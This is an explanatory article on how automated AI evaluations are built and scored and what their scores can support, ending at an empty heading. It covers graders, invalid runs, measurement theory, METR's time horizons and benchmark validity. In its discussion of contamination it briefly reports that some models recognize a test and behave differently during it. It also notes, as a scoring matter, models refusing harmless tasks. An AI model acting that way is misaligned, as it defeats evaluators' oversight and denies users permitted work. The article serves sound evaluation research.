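# Validity and reliability of automated evaluations of AI systems, and the handling of failed and invalid runs

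## What is an automated evaluation, and what do validity and reliability mean?

An automated evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which software, rather than a person, judges the individual answers. The software gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does and turns the record into a score, most often the percentage of tasks solved. A benchmark is a published evaluation that many groups run on many systems. Developers use the scores to compare models and to decide what to train for next. Lawmakers have started to use benchmarks too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025).

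The study of such tests turns on two words. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that somebody draws from a score. Reliability is the degree to which the score stays the same when somebody repeats the measurement under stated conditions. Both words come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, where Shepard (2016) counts a century of disagreement about the first of them. AI testing is at an earlier stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft US guidance that ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

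### One item, from prompt to score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Its welcome page includes a short example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can infer that somebody else holds a false belief. In one item (one question or task in an evaluation), Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the dataset gives "pantry" as the target, the answer that counts as right.

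The items themselves can make a score misleading. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so her belief about where it is is true, and a model that only tracks the sweater's location answers correctly without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. A question about Noah would be harder to pass that way, because he left before the move and would look in the bucket. Items like Hannah's are useful as controls, but a score based only on them would be poor evidence of whether a model can reason about false beliefs. An item can also have the wrong target answer, in which case every right answer is marked as a mistake.

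In the Inspect example, the evaluator puts the item in a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, collects an answer and then has the model criticise that answer. Without the criticism step, the same model may well score differently on the same items. A prompt template that differs from the one used in the model's training can also worsen the answers without raising an error message.

The evaluator also chooses the model's settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. A cap on tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) limits the length of a response, and a cap that is too low cuts off an answer the model was about to finish. In a sample command in the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, the evaluator sets the temperature to zero, allows 4,096 tokens, asks for five attempts at each item and stops any attempt after 50 messages. The evaluator has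 only partial control over other conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* that two companies can serve the same model with different limits on the length of text, or with its internal numbers rounded to save memory. Output varies even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

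The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model its tools and limits, and records what happens. For a story about a sweater, the harness does little. If the task is to write and run code, it must also start a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), carry commands and results back and forth, and enforce the time limit. The sandbox can crash or the connection can drop partway through, ending the record early through no fault of the model. If the evaluator keeps only the final percentages, nobody can later tell a wrong answer from a broken connection, which is why the Network advises keeping full logs of both the model's work and the grader's.

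The grader is the program or language model that turns the record into a verdict. Simple graders compare strings of text. Among those in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*, one looks for the target anywhere in the output and another, by default, looks for it at the end. Applied to the sweater, they behave like this:

| What the model writes | Target anywhere | Target at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
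| "She will look in the pantry" | correct | correct |
| "In the pantry, because she moved it there" | correct | incorrect |
| "In the bucket, not the pantry" | correct | correct |

The last answer is wrong but passes both rules. An evaluator can instead tell the model to finish with a line such as "ANSWER: pantry" and extract whatever follows the colon, but then a model that reasons well and omits the line gets no credit. For answers in free prose, the Inspect example uses a second language model to decide whether the output contains the target fact. That grader handles both word orders in the table, but it can also misjudge an answer or return text from which the harness cannot extract a verdict.

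The last step is to combine the results of repeated attempts, called runs. Suppose the model makes five runs at an item and gets one right. Its mean score is 20 per cent. It scores 100 per cent if one success is enough to count the item as solved, and zero under a majority vote. All three scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which one the evaluator measured.

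The instrument is everything that produces the score apart from the system under test: the items, the prompt format, the harness, the grader and the aggregation rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* counts a grader model as part of the instrument, and the table above shows why, since changing the grader can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### Validity

An evaluation's construct is the ability or tendency it is meant to measure, such as reasoning about beliefs, mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators infer it from the system's answers. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast a construct with a criterion, which is something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook.

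Validity concerns that inference. Shepard quotes the consensus definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which applies validity to the interpretation and use of scores, so "a valid test" is shorthand at best. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It is a modest step to conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs far more support, since human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems give little evidence about either. The same 75 per cent score may therefore be good evidence for the narrow claim even though it is not enough to support the broad one.

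Psychometricians distinguish several kinds of validity, and four of them recur in AI testing.

*Content validity* is the extent to which the items represent the whole construct rather than only a convenient part. A programming test made up of short, self-contained puzzles doesn't cover finding one's way around a large body of existing code. Automation adds pressure towards partial coverage because, as the Network notes, the decision to automate favours constructs that a machine can easily mark.

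*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score agrees with an outside standard that people already have reason to trust. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the predictive version as whether a score forecasts performance in real deployment. For a coding benchmark, one could check whether models with higher scores later get more of their changes accepted by the people who maintain the software. Often no such standard exists, which is why *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its framework.

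*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the intended ability and not some other one. If the sweater items measure reasoning about beliefs, then models that do well on them should also do well on other tests of that ability (convergent validity), and their scores should not correlate strongly with scores on plain questions about where objects are (discriminant validity). Hannah's item alone could not show discriminant validity.

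*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test setting. A medical chatbot may do well on tidy case descriptions from an exam but badly with patients, who may misspell drug names or not mention the important symptom until several messages into the conversation.

Researchers disagree about whether these are separate kinds of validity. Shepard describes reforms, beginning in the 1970s, that rejected having one type of validity for achievement tests and another for predictive tests. On that view, the single question is whether the conclusion drawn from a test holds, and several kinds of evidence help answer it. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the separate kinds because different claims need different ones. The disagreement matters little in practice, as long as nobody treats one kind of evidence as enough to show that a test is valid.

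### Reliability and two kinds of error

Reliability is relative to what the evaluator repeats. Running the same prompts again, rewording them, and passing the same answers to a second grader each test a different source of variation. An evaluation can give similar scores when the same prompts are run again but very different scores when they are reworded.

The everyday meaning of "reliability" is easily confused with its meaning in measurement. A model that solves an item on half of its attempts is unreliable in the everyday sense, but an evaluation that estimates its success rate at close to 50 per cent every time is a reliable measurement.

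The classical model of test scores, which psychometricians have used for decades, is a single line:

observed score = true score + error

In The SAGE Encyclopedia of Social Science Research Methods' *Reliability* (2004), the model comes with an assumption that is easy to miss. The true score is the expected value of the observed score, that is, its average over endless repetitions. The error therefore averages out to zero. But the "true" score in this sense need not be the true level of the ability. If the instrument adds ten points every time, the ten points are in the average too, and so they sit inside the true score. Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, makes the problem visible by splitting the error term:

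observed score = true score + systematic error + random error

Here the true score must mean the score a flawless instrument would give. Random error raises the score on some occasions and lowers it on others, so averaging over repetitions reduces it. Repetition does not reduce systematic error, because that shifts the score in the same direction every time.

Take a model that reasons correctly about beliefs in 60 per cent of cases, and test it in two ways. The first evaluation has 100 items and uses the grader that accepts the target anywhere in the text. On 20 or so of the items the model names the wrong place but mentions the right one in passing, and the grader lets these through. The second evaluation has a grader that makes no mistakes, but only ten items, which the evaluator draws afresh from a large pool for each repetition. Invented but plausible scores, in per cent:

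| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 items, lenient grader | 79 | 81 | 80 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| 10 items, accurate grader | 50 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The first evaluation is reliable but invalid as a measure of reasoning about beliefs. An error bar computed from its five scores would be narrow but centered on the wrong number. A single result from the second evaluation is far too noisy to trust, but more repetitions or more items would fix that. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that measures can be reliable without being valid. A thermometer maker would catch a constant error by comparing the thermometer with a reference instrument. Reasoning about beliefs has no reference instrument, so the evaluator has to find the lenient grader by reading the transcripts.

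A constant error often doesn't cancel when two models take the same test. A model that answers in one word never mentions the right place in passing, so if its ability is also 60 per cent, it scores 60, which is 20 points below the more talkative model.

Whether an error is systematic or random also depends on how the evaluator repeats the test. If a prompt's wording favors one model and every repetition uses that wording, the model's advantage recurs each time and counts as systematic error. If the evaluator instead writes ten wordings and picks one at random for each repetition, the effect of wording becomes random error, which averaging reduces. This is a large part of why the definition of reliability includes "under stated conditions".

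### Capability and propensity

Most automated evaluations test capability, meaning what a system can do. Others test propensity, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write code that exploits a security flaw, while a propensity evaluation might test whether it will write such code when a stranger asks.

A refusal, a response in which the model declines the task, shows that the model would not do the task in that run, but not whether it could. If an evaluator of capability records the refusal as a failure, the score drops and may understate the model's ability. This error is systematic because a model with strict safeguards will refuse the same items every time. The Network therefore allows evaluators who want the upper bound of a capability to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals, and asks them to document whether the developer's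 safeguards were on or off. In a propensity test, the same adjustments would remove the behaviour under study. If the claim is about how useful a product is to ordinary customers, refusing a harmless request is a failure even if the model could have done the task.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error by default and scores whatever the model produced, which on a capability item will usually mean zero. An option turns refusals into errors instead. The software cannot detect which claim the evaluator has in mind, so someone has to decide whether the default suits that claim.

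### Invalid and ambiguous runs

An invalid run yields no usable evidence about the construct because the environment, the grader or the set-up failed. For example, a run is invalid if the sandbox crashes before the model issues its first command, since the record would be the same however capable the model was.

Invalid runs complicate even simple averages. The Scoring Policy page gives an example with four items. The model gets the first right and the second wrong. On the third, the scoring code fails, and on the fourth, the grader model returns output that the software cannot read as a verdict. If the evaluation continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, which is one right answer out of two verdicts. Coverage, the share of planned runs that received a verdict, is also 0.5, but readers cannot tell this from the accuracy alone.

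A run is ambiguous when its record supports more than one verdict. Suppose the model works through the sweater story, writes that Hannah put the sweater in the pantry herself, and hits the token cap before it reaches its answer line. The model failed if the claim is about what it can do within that many tokens, but if the claim is about whether it can reason about beliefs, the unfinished text is, if anything, slight evidence for a pass. A grader that looks for the answer line will mark the run incorrect.

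## How does testing an AI system differ from measuring a physical quantity?

### Calibrating a balance

AI researchers borrow much of their vocabulary from physical measurement, as when they talk of calibrating graders or call benchmarks yardsticks. In metrology, the science of measurement, such terms have fixed meanings. The standard source is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The International Organization of Legal Metrology also issues it as its own vocabulary (OIML, 2012). Even specialists misuse these terms. According to IAG, an association of geoanalysts, most draft papers sent to analytical journals contain such errors.

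In the VIM, the measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. A measurement standard is a realization of a quantity's definition, with a stated value and uncertainty, that people use as a reference. A laboratory's reference standard is the one it sets aside for calibrating its other standards. A result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty is the spread of the values one can attribute to the measurand based on the available information.

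In calibration, a laboratory first finds out how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of standards, and then uses that relation to convert later readings into results. Suppose the laboratory needs to measure the mass of a steel part (the numbers are invented). It puts reference masses of 50, 100 and 200 grams on a balance, which displays 50.003, 100.006 and 200.012. Each reading is 0.006 per cent too high. The balance displays 150.009 for the steel part, so the laboratory divides by 1.00006 to get 150.000 grams.

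The result also needs an uncertainty. Suppose the certificates of the reference masses contribute 0.001 grams, the scatter of repeated weighings 0.002, and drift since the calibration another 0.002. If these errors are independent, the laboratory adds the squares of the three figures and takes the square root, which gives 0.003 grams. It then multiplies this by a coverage factor, a term from the VIM's definition, quoted by IAS (2022). (The term is unrelated to coverage as the share of runs that received a verdict.) A factor of two gives 150.000 ± 0.006 grams, at a probability of about 95 per cent. The reference masses have certificates from a better-equipped laboratory, whose own standards trace back through a national institute to the definition of the kilogram.

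A coding benchmark follows the same steps up to a point:

| Step | Balance | Coding benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the measurand | Mass of the part | Coding ability |
| Obtain references with known values | Three certified masses | No model has a certified ability |
| Compare readings with references | Display 0.006 per cent too high | Evaluators can only compare models' scores with other scores |
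| Correct the reading | Divide by 1.00006 | No known correction |
| State the uncertainty | ±0.006 g, from three named sources | Random error can be estimated, but the scores alone do not reveal a constant error |

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by measuring only a criterion, such as the share of a fixed set of 500 tasks that the model solves under fixed settings, but few people read a benchmark to learn only that.

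### Where the comparison breaks down

Mass has a place in physical laws that hold regardless of how anyone measures it. A beam balance compares weights and a collision experiment compares resistance to acceleration, yet the two methods agree. Coding ability has no comparable definition outside the tests. If one team writes contest puzzles and another collects repairs to old software, their tests may rank two models differently, and no physical law determines which ranking is right. Metrologists face part of this problem too. The VIM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of a measurand. For a steel part, the definition might not specify whether a film of moisture counts as part of its mass. For coding ability, definitional uncertainty may well exceed every other source of error.

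AI testing also has no reference standard like the masses used to calibrate scales. An evaluator could keep one model as a fixed comparison, which would show whether the test had drifted, but not how much ability the model has. Models can also become unavailable. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured when it introduced a new task suite in January 2026, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others (METR, 2026).

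Ten percentage points on a benchmark may not represent the same improvement at every score, whereas ten grams is the same amount of mass whether it is added to 40 grams or to 85. If 45 of a benchmark's 100 items are about equally hard, a small improvement can raise a model's score from 40 to 85 per cent, while the next ten points require solving much harder items. If some of those 45 items were replaced with hard ones, the same improvement would raise the score by less.

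An AI system can also learn from its tests, unlike a steel part being weighed. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that once developers optimize for a benchmark, it may come to measure a model's familiarity with the benchmark's structure. A model trained on the answers will score higher without any gain in the ability being tested, and some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

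A language model that grades another language model may well share its mistakes, whereas a balance has no errors in common with the steel part it weighs. If both models have learned the same false information about how a software library works, the grader passes code that relies on it. Agreement between the models is then weak evidence of correctness, so evaluators check graders against human verdicts.

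### Is ability a quantity at all?

All this assumes that ability is a quantity, which psychologists have argued about for most of a century. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether it was possible to measure sensations such as loudness. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement depends on physical addition, as when two masses are placed together in one pan of a balance, and that sensations can't be added this way. The committee did not reach agreement.

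The psychologist S. S. Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by widening the definition. Measurement, for him, is assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and different rules produce different types of scale:

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Sameness and difference | Any one-to-one relabelling | Codes for programming languages |
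| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these, and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Mass in grams |

Metrology also covers the weaker cases. A draft of the VIM's fourth edition (JCGM, 2023) has a chapter on nominal properties, which refers to their "examination".

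The type of scale matters when averaging scores. Suppose model A scores 30 and 90 per cent on two benchmarks, and model B scores 55 on both. The averages are 60 and 55, so A leads. But if the percentages show only the order of ability, averaging their logarithms is equally valid. Converted back into percentages, those averages are about 52 for A and 55 for B, so B leads. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption about the scale. Most leaderboards that average over benchmarks rely on some such assumption.

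Luce and Tukey showed in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964) that one can do better than order without Campbell's physical addition. Their method needs two attributes that jointly produce an outcome. Take the ability of a model and the easiness of a task, which together determine the probability of success. If the two simply add up, the order of the outcomes must obey certain rules. One is that a model with the higher probability on one task has the higher probability on every task (or at least never a lower one). Another, double cancellation, involves three models *a*, *b*, *c* and three tasks *x*, *y*, *z*:

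if *a* does at least as well on *y* as *b* does on *x*, and *b* does at least as well on *z* as *c* does on *y*, then *a* must do at least as well on *z* as *c* does on *x*.

This condition holds whenever each outcome is the sum of ability and easiness, because when the two premises are added, the ability of *b* and the easiness of *y* appear on both sides and cancel. Luce and Tukey proved that if the order of the outcomes satisfies this condition and a few more technical ones, both attributes have interval scales, so equal differences can be derived from order alone.

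In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), the psychologist Joel Michell argued that the claim that an attribute is quantitative is an empirical hypothesis, which could be false, and objected that his colleagues had hardly ever checked it. Stevens's definition had let psychologists skip the question because it counted any rule for assigning numerals as measurement. Michell called a discipline pathological if its members take its central hypothesis for granted and then hide from themselves that they have done so.

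In *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004), Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh accepted much of Michell's criticism of the classical model, which treats a score as a true score plus error. They rejected the criticism for later models such as Rasch's, in which the log odds of success equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. That formula includes the hypothesis that ability is quantitative, so testing how well the model fits also tests this hypothesis. The test covers the model's other assumptions too, but scientists can rarely test a hypothesis alone. Michell was not persuaded, because an attribute whose levels can be ordered but are not quantities might produce data that fit about as well.

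Whether test scores measure a quantity or only give an ordering is easier to investigate for AI systems than it was for people. A pupil remembers a question after answering it, but an evaluator can give a model the same task a hundred times from a fresh start and estimate its probability of success directly. Evaluators could use these estimates to check Luce and Tukey's conditions across models and tasks. Until someone does this for a benchmark, it's safer to treat its scores as an ordering, and even the ordering may depend on the mix of tasks.

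### Thermometers without a reference

The contrast with physics was less stark before reference standards existed. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how people validated thermometers when they had nothing trustworthy to check them against. One can read temperature from a mercury thermometer only by knowing how mercury expands with temperature, and finding that out by experiment requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, because nobody can test the law that links the reading to the quantity.

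Even the boiling point of water, one of the thermometer's fixed points, varied noticeably with the vessel and how much air the water held. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead. To test thermometers between the fixed points, Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and compared the reading with the calculated temperature. Mercury thermometers agreed best with the calculation, but it assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, and checking that assumption required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

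In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used a test that assumed much less: if a type of thermometer is right, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. The test ruled out the mercury thermometer, though it could not prove the air thermometer right. Chang describes this history as epistemic iteration, in which people started from the sensation of warmth, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct it. Kelvin later developed a theory of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance.

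The lack of a reference standard is therefore no reason to give up on measuring ability. Researchers can also apply Regnault's test to benchmarks by building two versions with the same method but different tasks, and checking whether they agree. Measuring ability may still not succeed as measuring temperature did, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity with a theory behind it, and coding ability may turn out to be a loose collection of skills.

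### Ability in units of human working time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability in a unit that everyone understands. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that a system succeeds at in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter.

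METR hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable times. Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every run as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

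Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly the probability of success, *p*, falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. For an invented system with a horizon of 120 minutes and a *β* of 1 (using natural logarithms), *p* is 80 per cent at 30 minutes, 50 per cent at 120 and 20 per cent at 480.

A stopwatch can be checked against a national time standard, but here it measures how long a person takes to do a task. Getting from that time to the AI's ability requires statistical inference. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the time-horizon chart does not plot a direct measurement of a physical quantity, as the Keeling Curve does for atmospheric carbon dioxide. Researchers have to choose the tasks, the people to time and the curve to fit, and none of these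 choices has a uniquely right answer.

METR came close to running Regnault's test in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, with much overlap. The estimated time horizon of a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Most new estimates stayed inside the old confidence intervals, but only because those intervals are wide. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the change in tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The subject of the tasks matters much more. In a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

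An AI system's time horizon depends partly on which people are timed on the tasks. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The same system would have a far longer horizon in contractor time than in maintainer time. The averaging method matters less. METR says that an arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25 per cent. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, since people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took these attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

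If a convention multiplies every human time by the same number, it multiplies every horizon by that number too and does not change the doubling time. This is one reason METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. An error that grows with task length is more harmful. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only 5 of them, so consistently misjudging how long such tasks take would distort the recent trend.

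The logistic formula can also lower a system's time horizon when its results improve. For a system as strong as Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

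Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, they modeled difficulty as a smooth function that never falls as human time rises, and estimated its shape from the data. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal ratios of human time therefore don't correspond to equal steps in AI ability, even though human time may be a ratio scale for people's work.

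Nguyen and Fithian's Rasch-type model predicted performance on unseen tasks better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is less relevant to the newest systems. When they plotted the model's ability values without converting them to minutes, the result nearly matched the baseline horizons after rescaling. The familiar horizon chart may therefore track ability reasonably well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

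On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software. A regularization term, which penalizes large values of *β*, had made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing its effect lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR found the mistake while the suite was running out of hard tasks, which makes the results more sensitive to such modelling choices. A progress report for February from METR (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated".

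When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite took more than 30 hours. If a system solves most of the tasks, there is very little data to determine the upper end of the curve. A kitchen scale has a similar limit, but its maker can find it by loading the scale with known masses.

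Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next revision on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the revision adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none useful. Longer tasks can raise the highest level of ability a test can measure, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond the range they studied. A test is also no longer an automated evaluation if people have to judge the answers.

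### What carries over from metrology

Metrologists can do much of their routine work without a reference standard. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) lists repeatability conditions: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short time. For an AI evaluation, that means fixing the model version, provider, prompts, harness, grader, and token and time limits, and finishing before the provider changes anything. An evaluator who reports the spread of repeated scores should say which of these stayed fixed.

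An uncertainty budget lists every known source of uncertainty along with its size and the way the sources combine. METR's March analysis comes close to one. For the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours on the standard analysis, or of recent models generally, METR gives these figures:

| Source | Effect on the horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
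| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35 per cent lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40 per cent lower |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30 per cent lower, with 0 to 60 per cent possible |

The laboratory with the balance could combine its three errors by adding their squares because they were independent and equally likely to go either way. The four errors here meet neither condition. Correcting three of them would lower the estimate, and they overlap because a handful of tasks can affect several of them at once. When METR made two of the corrections together, using only private tasks and adjusting for noisy human times, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR warns against relying on the exact number. Still, the usual error bar doesn't show that the plausible corrections would mostly lower the estimate.

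Control measurements are the easiest of the three to adopt. A laboratory weighs the same check mass every morning, and if the reading changes, it suspects the balance. An evaluator can do the same with a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are stored locally, so that no provider can alter it. When METR replaced its harness, it ran five models as controls on the same tasks with the old software and the new. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old harness; o3's horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 on the new one. On the enlarged suite, o3's figures were 116 and 119 minutes. Controls can also test the grader. A solution known to be correct should pass and an empty file should fail. If either result is wrong, the evaluator has found a fault in the instrument before testing any model.

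## Does the test measure what its name says?

### Building a validity argument

A validity argument is the reasoning from a score to a particular conclusion, set out so that other people can challenge each step. Such an argument could be made for scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the project's programmers addressed it, and has to change the code. Software then runs hidden tests written for the programmers' own solution, and the model passes if every test succeeds.

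The first step in the argument is to state the claim. "The model solved 80 per cent of these tasks" needs almost no defence, but a buyer or regulator wants a claim more like "the model can repair most faults in software it has not seen before".

The next step is to define the construct. For a test of software repair, this means deciding whether the skill includes asking the person who reported the fault what they meant, and whether a repair counts if it works but no maintainer would want to keep it. SWE-bench Verified leaves out the asking and counts the unwanted repair as a success. Designers who don't settle such questions before writing the items will settle them by accident as they write.

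The evaluator then has to show that the test items represent the construct. The original SWE-bench took its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, so a high score is weak evidence about performance in other languages or on a company's private code. Choosing items that are easy to grade can also narrow the sample. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, includes only problems whose answer is an integer or another easily checked expression. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* warns that such problems usually require rather different skills from other mathematics.

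The fourth step is to rule out other explanations of the score. A model might pass because it memorized the published repair or because the tests are too lenient, and it might fail because the tests reject good work or because it got the output format wrong. Each explanation needs a check whose result would be different if that explanation were true. For example, an evaluator can check for formatting problems by testing the model on trivial tasks that use the same format.

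Finally, the evaluator checks criterion validity by comparing scores with outcomes outside the test. Widely used benchmarks need all of these steps too. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells peer reviewers that wide use does not imply validity.

### What 445 benchmark papers contained

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers supply such an argument. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions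 about each: what its makers meant to measure, where they got the items, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, which leaves about 41 per cent of the 445 with a widely agreed definition. In 12.3 per cent of the papers, the test items came entirely from convenience samples, meaning data that happened to be at hand. Another 27.0 per cent used convenience samples in part, though the review's recommendations give 27.0 per cent as the total for full and partial use. Convenience samples are risky because, for example, questions reused from an exam that forbids calculators will have numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it handles larger ones.

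Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether the leading model was better or scored higher by chance. Just over half (53.4 per cent) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers' judgements were not very reliable. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement had a mean Brennan-Prediger kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the same answer for about 76 per cent of papers. The exact share of contested definitions is therefore uncertain, but 16 per cent is low even allowing for coding errors. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and a test may be good even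 if the paper about it doesn't argue for its validity.

Bean and colleagues turned the gaps into eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems:

| Recommendation | What it involves | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, its scope, and separate measures of any sub-skills | Clear definition, but no separate measures of reading and logic |
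| Measure only the phenomenon | Checks on answer format, answer extraction and unrelated skills | Slips in arithmetic cost marks; software could do the arithmetic |
| Use representative items | Deliberate sampling, quality checks, varied wording | Diverse problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | A record of what came from where, and a comparison with the original | All items were new |
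| Prepare for contamination | Tests for leaked items, and a set held back | Needs held-back items; scores drop on new, similar questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Sample size and uncertainty for the main scores | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Sorting the failures to see whether the intended skill caused them | None at first; other researchers did it later |
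| Justify construct validity | Reasons that connect the definition, the tasks and real uses | Comparison with other maths sets, but no case for logical reasoning in general |

They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths, but want more clarity when people read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Faulty items and how auditors chose them

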